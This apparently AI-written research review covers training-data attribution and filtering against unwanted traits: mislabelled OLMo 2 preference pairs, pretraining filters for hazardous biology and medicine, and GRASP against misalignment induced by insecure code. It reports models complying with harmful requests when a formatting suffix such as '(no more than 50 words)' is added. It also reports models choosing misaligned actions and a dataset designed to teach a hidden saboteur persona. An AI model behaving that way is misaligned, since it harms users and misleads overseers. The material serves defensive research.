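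Pan and colleagues also found a case where deletion made a bias worse. They trained models to predict occupations from 10,000 biographies plus 150 with a gender bias, and measured how much more often the model recognized male physicians than female ones. For Llama the gap was 0.16. Deleting 100 examples chosen by gradient similarity reduced it to 0.14, but a filter based on general-purpose text embeddings increased it to 0.28, even though half of the examples it deleted were biased. Pan and colleagues think the filter also removed unbiased examples that the model needed for the task.

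### Mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2's preference data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that nobody planted. After supervised fine-tuning, the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 7B on 378,341 preference pairs. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the preferred response, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected response.

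The resulting model still refused plainly harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of samples when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". On 120 prompts of this kind from real users, it gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, while the model before preference training almost never did.

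The researchers collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. They ran the model's responses from before and after preference training through the earlier model, and used the average difference in activations as a probe. Adding this vector to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% when a formatting instruction was present, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers then computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected response in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe.

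They compared this ranking with LESS, with a judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one, and with random selection. For each ranking they either deleted the top pairs or swapped the preferred and rejected labels, then repeated the preference training. The table shows the rate of harmful responses.

| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
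|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

The probe gave the best results for both deletion and label swapping. Deleting 30,000 pairs gave the 63% reduction mentioned earlier, and swapping their labels instead gave the 78% reduction. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradient similarity and $500 with the judge, though the probe's figure excludes the cost of building it.

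But the judge reached 3.48% by deleting only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data. Much of the harm therefore came from a small group of pairs that a language model could recognize by reading them. In the pairs the probe ranked highest, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were reversed. Results for random deletion varied by about a point, so differences of that size may be chance.

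To find bad sources, the researchers also counted how often each of the 20 models had written the preferred response in the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair that contained a response from the four most over-represented models. This worked best when they ranked the pairs with a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 prompts separately and keeps the highest similarity. The rate then fell to 1.17%, an 84% reduction according to Goodfire's web version of the study. With the ordinary probe, it fell to 2.33%.

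Dropping sources is much less precise. The best four models had written the preferred response in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the researchers also dropped the pairs in which those models had written the rejected response. These sources were only moderately worse than the rest. The most over-represented model had 1.44% of its preferred responses in the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.8%. The researchers report no run that dropped four sources at random, so some of the improvement may come from removing so much preference data. However, scores on a mathematics test did not fall, so discarding the data did little visible harm.

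### Why swapping beat deletion

The form of preference training used here, direct preference optimization (DPO), moves the weights along

∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)

multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the model already ranks the pair. Swapping the labels reverses the sign, so it replaces a mislabelled pair's push toward compliance with one toward refusal. To first order, it should therefore have about twice the effect of deletion.

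The results for smaller interventions don't fit this account. At 3,000 pairs, swapping did worse than deletion with all three scoring methods, and with the judge's ranking it did no better than deletion at any size. The researchers suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. That could explain why a small swap has a weak effect, but not why reversing bad pairs would help less than removing them.

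Part of the benefit at 30,000 pairs also did not depend on choosing the right pairs. Swapping random pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses to 4.96%, while deleting random pairs left it at 6.67%. This is plausibly because wrong labels weaken preference training in general, which moves the model back toward its earlier state, where the behaviour was almost absent. Random swapping also lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to 68.5%, closer to the 53.8% the model scored before preference training, which supports this explanation. Compared with random versions of the same intervention, choosing pairs with the probe lowered harmful responses by 3.8 points for deletion and 3.3 points for swapping.

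So the gap between 63% and 78% probably overstates the benefit of correcting labels. A list of 30,000 suspicious pairs also includes many with correct labels, and swapping those creates new errors. Epifano's rewritten medical answers are better evidence for correction, because he knew every answer he replaced was bad.

### Scoring against a concept

An influence function that starts from a single test answer can pick out training examples that merely share its words. In one example from *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When the researchers grouped the training data by topic with a sparse autoencoder, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest. The paper's method replaces the test answer with a concept direction, such as one for "evil", so φ becomes the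 strength of that direction in the model's activations. The groups it ranked highest were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. The researchers ranked the examples with ordinary influence functions, Concept Influence and the two probe scores described above, then retrained without the highest-ranked examples. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. For sycophancy, the difference score did best on the opinion and medical datasets.

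The simplest probe sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum isn't overtly evil, so the activations it produces in the model may have little in common with an "evil" direction, even if training on it makes the model worse. *Concept Influence* recommends gradient-based methods when the training data and the unwanted behaviour concern very different subjects.

The researchers also trained on only the highest-scoring examples. This complements deletion because it tests whether those examples are enough to teach the trait, even when the remaining data could teach it too. On the insecure-code dataset, training on the full mixture gave an "evil" score of about 1%, while training on a subset chosen by influence gave about 10%. Some of the examples could therefore teach the trait much more strongly when they were not mixed with harmless ones.

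The earlier experiment, in which a model trained on 5% of the data was as capable as one trained on all of it, used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. About 2–3% of the collection is toxic. Training on everything raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3, while training on the 5% that the simplest probe ranked safest raised it only to 0.8. That probe needed the least compute of the methods and worked best here.

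### Predicting a trait before training

The scores so far rank individual examples. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues instead tried to predict the effect of a whole dataset without training on it. They ran each example through the untrained model, took the activations at the last token, and averaged them to get a vector h. They then asked the model test questions while adding a multiple of that vector to its activations at every layer:

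a′ = a + αh

If the model's answers shifted toward a trait, they predicted that fine-tuning would cause the same shift. For Qwen3-14B, making the predictions took about 450 seconds, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. Adding a random vector instead did not reveal the hidden preferences, and neither had the keyword search or GPT-4o. The table compares the predictions with the actual results in Qwen3-14B.

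| Target of the dataset | Preference before training | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four datasets, but badly underestimated the effect for Reagan. It also underestimated the preference for pandas in Qwen2.5-32B, predicting 23.2% when the actual rate was 63.4%.

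The safety predictions were less useful. Wang and colleagues predicted unsafe response rates of 52.1% and 47.3% for two sets of ordinary instructions, and about 45% for both secure and insecure code. The predictions correctly ordered the two datasets within each kind, but after training, both code datasets produced higher rates than either set of instructions.

The way α was chosen also favours the method. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. At some higher values, the model stopped producing coherent text. A developer who doesn't know what training will do has no obvious way to choose the right value, so the method is better for flagging a suspicious dataset than for estimating how strong a trait will become.

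### Better scores and entanglement

Deletion worked best where the bad examples differed from the rest in origin, subject or label. Pan and colleagues took their bad examples from a separate dataset, *Concept Influence* mixed two distinct halves, and Goodfire's bad pairs had reversed labels. The financial-advice control and the refusal examples in the OLMo 3 study also fit this pattern. In several of these cases, good examples of handling the same situation remained after deletion. Goodfire's dataset, for instance, also had many pairs that correctly labeled refusal as the preferred response.

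Better scores help find bad examples that a reader would miss, but their usefulness for deletion depends on how much the examples differ in how strongly they push the model toward a trait. Suppose these pushes follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σ. If σ is a tenth of m, almost every example pushes by a similar amount. Deleting the top 10% then removes only about 12% of the total push, even if every score is exact, compared with about 10% for random deletion.

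Deleting examples can work better if the average push is near zero, so that about half of the examples push away from the trait. Deleting the top 8% lowers the average of the rest by about 0.16 standard deviations, which can turn a slight push toward the trait into a push away from it. Goodfire's scores averaged near zero, which may help explain why deleting 30,000 of 378,341 pairs had such a large effect. However, those scores are cosine similarities, which measure only the direction of each push, not its size.

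In *From Data to Behavior*, by contrast, every example in the dataset carried the bias, so there was no clean subset to keep. This uniformity also makes the signal easy to detect in an average. Wang and colleagues cite it as part of the reason that as few as four examples were enough to predict an increase in the preference for Reagan. They did not test mixtures of biased and normal data, or use their method to choose examples for deletion.

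A good score also can't separate a trait from a skill if the same examples teach both. This could have been a problem for the behaviour Goodfire studied, which involved following formatting instructions too readily. But after the researchers deleted the 30,000 pairs, the model's instruction-following score was 71.7%, compared with 70.9% before. The model could evidently learn to follow instructions from other pairs, so deletion worked in a case where entanglement was weak. A harder test would use a skill that the model can't learn without the high-scoring examples.

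## Filtering pretraining data: knowledge, toxicity and later relearning

Deletion should work best on things a model can learn only from recognizable text. Specialist knowledge is the clearest example. A model can learn the details of a laboratory technique only from documents that describe it or something very similar, whereas it can pick up a rude tone almost anywhere. Removing those documents before pretraining also avoids the problem of traits the model already had, because an untrained model has none.

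Developers already filter pretraining data, though mostly for broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal information and "not safe for work" material from one model's corpus and lists filters for individual harms as future work.

### Keeping a model ignorant of one subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of biological threats. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover weapons-related biology that is harmless in itself, so the test serves as a proxy for knowledge too dangerous to publish.

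The filter had two stages. A language model first extracted technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a keyword search flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents passed this check and needed no further review. A classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to delete. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

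The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" deleted every flagged document without using the classifier, which removed about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the higher-quality data used at the end. The "weak filter" treated the main pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final stage. The classifier cleared many flagged documents, so the filter deleted about 5% of the data in that stage.

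The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge possible answers without seeing a list of options, and they still did worse than the unfiltered model when they saw the options. Their scores outside biology did not noticeably drop. Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes the target subject, was about as effective at this stage and somewhat more effective on questions with listed options.

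The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly weakened Circuit Breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is probably because Circuit Breaking blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model never acquired it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much training in absolute terms.

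Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the subject, asking for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, since filtering removes facts but leaves the general ability to read a scientific text, which developers want to keep. This weakness matters for models that can search the web. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model largely fixed it, although no combination of defences withstood every test.

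These results resemble the earlier worked example in which a few hundred strong examples carry the whole signal. A crude keyword filter was good enough because the developer could delete far more than necessary and still keep more than 90% of the data. The evidence is limited to one model size, one subject and multiple-choice questions, and the models had no instruction training.

### Filtering single tokens

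A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is a problem. Suppose a filter is meant to remove medical text, and 40 of a document's 1,000 tokens are about medicine. If the filter keeps the document, the model trains on all 40, but deleting it also removes 960 useful tokens. A model can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in its English training documents.

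Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for unwanted knowledge, since small models can learn it well enough to measure. They wanted to remove it while preserving biology, its closest neighbour.

They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described what each of the autoencoder's directions responded to, and another picked out the 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these directions. Its neighbours then also counted if they activated at least one, and this step repeated until no more tokens qualified. The neighbour rule captures whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" instead of just "catheter".

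Labelling an entire pretraining corpus this way would cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. It has 224 million parameters and achieved an F1 score of 0.89 on a test set, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

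They then tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input but the model does not learn to predict them, so masking changes only the training updates. With removal, a placeholder replaces each flagged token, and the model does not learn to predict that either. Removal hides the medical text completely but leaves gaps in the context.

For models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

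To express the effect in terms of computation, they asked how much an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token removal. The second figure is probably less exact than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest models trained. Those models had 61 million parameters. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when the amount of data grows in proportion to model size, they used roughly 1/870 of the largest models' compute.

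The effect was also large on other tests. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on general subjects. On medical questions asked in ordinary language, models trained with token filtering received at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's score for correctness. One filtered model produced the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, which is encouraging because developers care most about large models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found a selective effect that grew with scale, but the effect did not last through further training. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in language models, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few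 examples a filter misses.

### Unlearning and imperfect labels

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method, which trains the model to move its activations on unwanted text toward a random vector while keeping its activations on other text the same. RMU initially raised the medical loss much more than filtering did, but this advantage disappeared quickly during relearning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed only about a thirteenth as much medical text as the token-removal model to match the unfiltered model's medical loss, a third as much as the loss-masking model, and two-thirds as much as the document-filtered model. The gap between RMU and filtering grew with model size.

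Filtering whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported a factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance*. The models, subjects and unlearning methods all differed, so durability probably depends a lot on how thoroughly the filter removes the subject.

When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold and deleting more text. This removes nearly all the unwanted text but only part of the useful text, and a large enough model can still learn what it needs from the rest. However, the more aggressive filters reduced performance overall. Gradient routing and its later variant, selective gradient masking, aim to tolerate label errors better by sending the updates from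 flagged text into removable parameters.

### Why a disposition is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their success did not match earlier results on toxic text. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these were not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the results differ because knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, while a propensity, such as a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests, needs no precise knowledge.

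Precise knowledge is harder for a model to recover after filtering than a general behavior. If a procedure depends on ten details, each with ten equally plausible values, a model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing them all, and text about other subjects helps little. Complying with a request or refusing it, however, is a choice between two options, and both appear throughout ordinary text. Likewise, a model can insult people with words it learned from novels and news reports, and deleting the most toxic pages leaves many milder examples in the data.

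Filtering also affects control differently for medical knowledge and toxicity. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model generalized poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Their explanation for the token-removal model's success is that it only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on filtered data has seen most of the words in a toxic sentence, just not in that combination. Even for medicine, the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

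The distinction between knowledge and propensity is still a hypothesis, and one large experiment shows that filtering can partly change a propensity. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave badly partly because their training data contain so many stories about AI behaving badly. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and another on ordinary data after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary data, making up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems acted badly for one model and well for the other.

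The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had generated documents about situations similar to some of these scenarios, and held out the rest to test whether the effect would generalize.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios with related documents | Misaligned choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
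| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding them alone. Like Epifano's corrected medical advice, the good examples show the model what to do, which can't be done by only deleting bad ones.

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model was not strongly inclined to misbehave. The experiment is better evidence that good examples create a preference for aligned actions than that ordinary data create a preference for misaligned ones. The reported error bars measure variation across prompt wordings, not across repeated training runs.

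The differences partly survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered one after this later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on more examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to target later.

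### When toxic data made toxicity easier to suppress

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering toxic text can backfire. The argument is based on superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. If a concept is rare in the training data, the model may give it a direction that overlaps heavily with those of more common concepts. Suppressing the rare concept would then disturb the others.

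They measure the entanglement of feature i by its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here each v is a unit vector. The measure uses the absolute value because two opposite directions are as hard to adjust separately as two identical ones. It covers only overlapping directions, so it is narrower than entanglement between a skill and a trait in general.

Some overlap is unavoidable. With N directions in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one pair must satisfy

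|vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer with four dimensions on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source cycled through the same four symbols in its own way, so the model had 12 features to represent. According to the formula, the most entangled pair of features must have an entanglement of at least 0.43. They made one source rarer than the others and trained the model ten times on each mixture. As the rare source became more common, the entanglement of its features fell sharply toward the average for the rest, about 0.8.

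They then trained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive content. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points while keeping the amount of clean text constant. Without any intervention, models trained on more 4chan data were generally more toxic, but they were also better at recognizing toxic text. Probes on their attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, classified toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average, and more heads had unusually accurate probes.

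These accurate heads matter for steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text. The researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a prompt asking for respectful output. The table shows toxicity, from 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a test with prompts about 13 demographic groups. It also shows the loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means more damage to general ability.

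| Intervention after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
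| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but became less toxic under every intervention. In the most persuasive comparison, weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with much less damage to general ability. The 4chan model's advantage was small with supervised fine-tuning. With steering, the advantage peaked at around 10% 4chan data and shrank at higher percentages.

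The entanglement explanation does not fit the results perfectly. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, but it should have done less damage to the 4chan model if toxicity had a cleaner direction there. The same nominal strength may have produced a larger shift in the 4chan model, which would explain both the lower toxicity and the greater damage. Li and colleagues also did not measure overlap between directions outside the toy model. In OLMo they measured probe accuracy, which can improve even if the overlap stays the same.

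The experiment is also small, with models of about a billion parameters trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens. It covers one trait, and the best amount of bad data would probably differ in a larger model. The approach depends on keeping the later intervention in place, because without one, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. It is therefore poorly suited to hazardous knowledge in an openly released model, whose developer cannot control what later users do with it. It is more plausible for a company that controls its model's deployment and wants the model to recognize toxic language.

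### What complete filtering leaves open

Filtering works best for knowledge, but even there it does not guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the removed material later. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that a model trained without a harmful dataset is not necessarily slow to learn it, even if the model contains no information about it.

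They imagine a safe dataset S and a harmful dataset H, drawn independently of each other. Complete filtering means that the developer trains only on S. The final weights Θ then depend on S and on random choices made during training, neither of which has any connection with H. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another,

I(H; Θ) = 0

So the weights contain no information about the excluded sample H, but that doesn't determine how quickly the model would learn it later. Safe data may have taught the model the background that makes H easy to understand, just as a student who knows a subject will learn an unseen textbook faster than one who doesn't. The learning speed also depends on how strongly a change in the weights changes the model's outputs, which the similarity factor K in the first section reflects. This sensitivity can differ between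 two models that are equally independent of H.

Rosati and colleagues present this as a limit on what filtering can guarantee, and they do not claim that filtering is useless. Deleting data may well slow relearning in practice. A guarantee would need further assumptions about how the model learns. A measurement like the one in *Deep Ignorance* applies only to the training procedures the researchers tried.

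The argument also depends on S and H being independent. In real datasets, safe and harmful text often share authors, sources and subjects. If the safe text contains weak traces of the harmful text, the remaining data carry information about what the developer deleted, and even the first step of the argument fails.

### Adding an opposing gradient

Filtering gives the model no instruction about the deleted subject, so whatever it learns there comes from the remaining data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add such an instruction by using some of the deleted documents as negative examples during pretraining. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of training step are

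ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(deleted text)

The first lowers the loss on the remaining text, and the second raises the loss on the unwanted subject, with c setting the strength of the second. The method therefore intervenes on both the data and the updates.

The researchers again used medicine as the unwanted subject. They ranked documents by medical content, removed the top 20% of the corpus, and used the top 5% for suppression, with one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives this amount relative to document filtering alone. For the RMU comparison, they applied RMU to the filtered model after pretraining.

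| Parameters | Token filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The advantage grew with model size, although the largest model used slightly different settings. In that model, suppression had little effect on general text but made predictions in biology somewhat worse than filtering alone did. The absolute amount of relearning was still tiny compared with pretraining. On medical exam questions, the benefit over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the test at the two largest sizes. The multiple of 20 therefore applies to one measure of recovery, not to protection in general.

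The timing of suppression affected how much useful knowledge the model lost. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining made relearning slower than starting at the beginning. But at 521 million parameters, an early start kept about 85% of that benefit and did less damage to biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model first has to develop separate representations for medicine and related subjects, and that larger models may do so earlier. Until then, raising the loss on medical text also disrupts features used for other subjects, which is entanglement in the broad sense.

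The optimizer could cause similar damage. It normally keeps running averages of past gradients, and when ordinary and suppression steps shared these averages, performance on biology got much worse. Most of the extra loss on medical text then disappeared within the first few steps of relearning. Keeping separate averages largely solved both problems.

Suppression also helped without filtering in the smallest model, but the trade-off was worse because ordinary training steps kept teaching the model the subject that the suppression steps worked against. Filtering first removes most of that conflict, but it makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly selects a useful document for suppression, the model doesn't learn from it and also trains against its content.

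## Removing an unwanted direction from the updates

The suppression steps of Glarou and Jaggi depend on a classifier that separates bad documents from good ones. No classifier can do that when every training example combines the same unwanted trait with something useful. Two methods address this case by keeping all the examples and blocking learning along one direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) removes the direction from the gradients. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, removes it from the activations during training.

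### How a dataset ties a persona to a task

According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, the creators of the insecure-code dataset asked GPT-4o for hidden, subtle vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. This request fixed both the task (writing vulnerable code) and the persona (someone concealing harm) in every example, so the creators' intent is a common cause of the two. People in general write flawed code for many reasons, so the correlation between task and persona is spurious and holds only because of how the creators made this dataset.

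GRASP treats the gradient of example i, for one weight matrix, as a sum of two parts:

gᵢ = αᵢ u vᵀ + tᵢ

Here u and v are vectors of length one. The matrix u vᵀ measures how strongly an input lies along v and writes a proportional amount along u. The number αᵢ is the strength of the persona in the example, and tᵢ is everything else, which is mainly the task. The method rests on three assumptions:

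- The persona is coherent, so u and v are the same in every example and only the positive number αᵢ varies.
- The task is complex. The average of the tᵢ, written μ, spreads about evenly over r components, such as SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords. The rest of each tᵢ is noise that averages out.
- The persona is surprising, which means that its average strength, a, is much greater than the size of μ and the noise left after averaging.

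The last assumption is the strongest. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a pretrained model can already write code, so the task itself produces moderate gradients. But the model assigns a low probability to all of the code coming from a saboteur, and safety training has made that persona even less likely, so learning it should take a larger change.

### Finding the direction and blocking it

GRASP trains the model twice and doesn't require anyone to label examples. The first run is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, which adds an update ΔW to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, ordered by their strength σ. GRASP keeps the u and v of the strongest term in each ΔW and discards the rest of the first run.

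A short argument explains why the strongest term should be the persona. Give every pair of unit vectors (x, y) the score xᵀ ΔW y, divided by the number of examples. The strongest singular pair is the one with the highest score. Since the task spreads over r components, it can change any pair's score by at most m/√r, where m is the size of μ. The persona's own pair therefore scores at least a − m/√r. Any other pair scores at most a times its overlap with the persona's pair, plus m/√r. So the highest-scoring pair must satisfy

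overlap ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r)

minus a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The overlap is the cosine between x and u multiplied by the cosine between y and v, ignoring signs. If the persona and the average task gradient are equally strong and the task has 100 components, the overlap is at least 0.8. If the task is five times as strong as the persona, the guarantee drops to zero, and more data of the same kind will not restore it.

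The second run starts again from the original model. At every step, GRASP replaces the gradient g of each matrix with

g − (g · u vᵀ) u vᵀ

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The component of the weights along u vᵀ then stays close to its pretrained value. Under the same assumptions, a second theorem shows that the projection removes nearly all of the persona's gradient, while the loss to the task stays within the 1/√r limit mentioned earlier.

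Optimizers in the Adam family rescale the gradient after the projection, which can reintroduce some of the blocked component. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in one of their models. The component made up 72% of the size of the ordinary update on average, but only 1.5% of GRASP's update.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose a weight matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and the dataset has two examples. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of each matrix, and each gradient stands for the weight change it causes, ignoring the sign and the learning rate.

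| | Full gradient | Persona part | Task part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | (3, 1; 1, 0) | (2, 2; 0, 0) | (1, −1; 1, 0) |
| Second example | (1, 3; 0, −1) | (2, 2; 0, 0) | (−1, 1; 0, −1) |
| Sum | (4, 4; 1, −1) | (4, 4; 0, 0) | (0, 0; 1, −1) |

GRASP uses only the full gradients. Their sum has singular values of about 5.7 and 1.4. The singular vectors for the larger value are u = (1, 0) and v = (0.71, 0.71), so u vᵀ = (0.71, 0.71; 0, 0). This matrix adds the two inputs, multiplies the sum by 0.71, and writes the result to the first output.

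In the second run, the first example's gradient has a component of 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 ≈ 2.83 along u vᵀ. Subtracting 2.83 u vᵀ, which is (2, 2; 0, 0), leaves exactly the task part, (1, −1; 1, 0). The same step recovers the task part of the second example.

However, if only the first input is active, the projected gradient still raises the first output by 1, compared with 3 before. GRASP stops the model from learning to produce that output in response to one particular pattern of inputs, but other patterns can still lead to it. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the projection removes one dimension out of about 16.8 million, which protects the task but leaves many other ways to learn the trait.

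### Three experiments with GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, then sampled 100 answers to each of the usual eight questions. They measured performance on the task by how often the model wrote vulnerable code for 1,000 new prompts. The original model did so 39.9% of the time. For comparison, they also ran the same gradient projection with a direction computed from answers a judge had labelled aligned or misaligned.

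| Method | Passes through the data | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 2 | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Projection with a labelled direction | 1 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Projection with a labelled direction | 2 | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP | 2 | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP | 3 | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| CAFT, principal components | – | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | – | 2.4% | 87.3% |

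The misalignment rates leave out incoherent answers. When the researchers counted those too, ordinary LoRA scored 59.1% and GRASP still scored zero.

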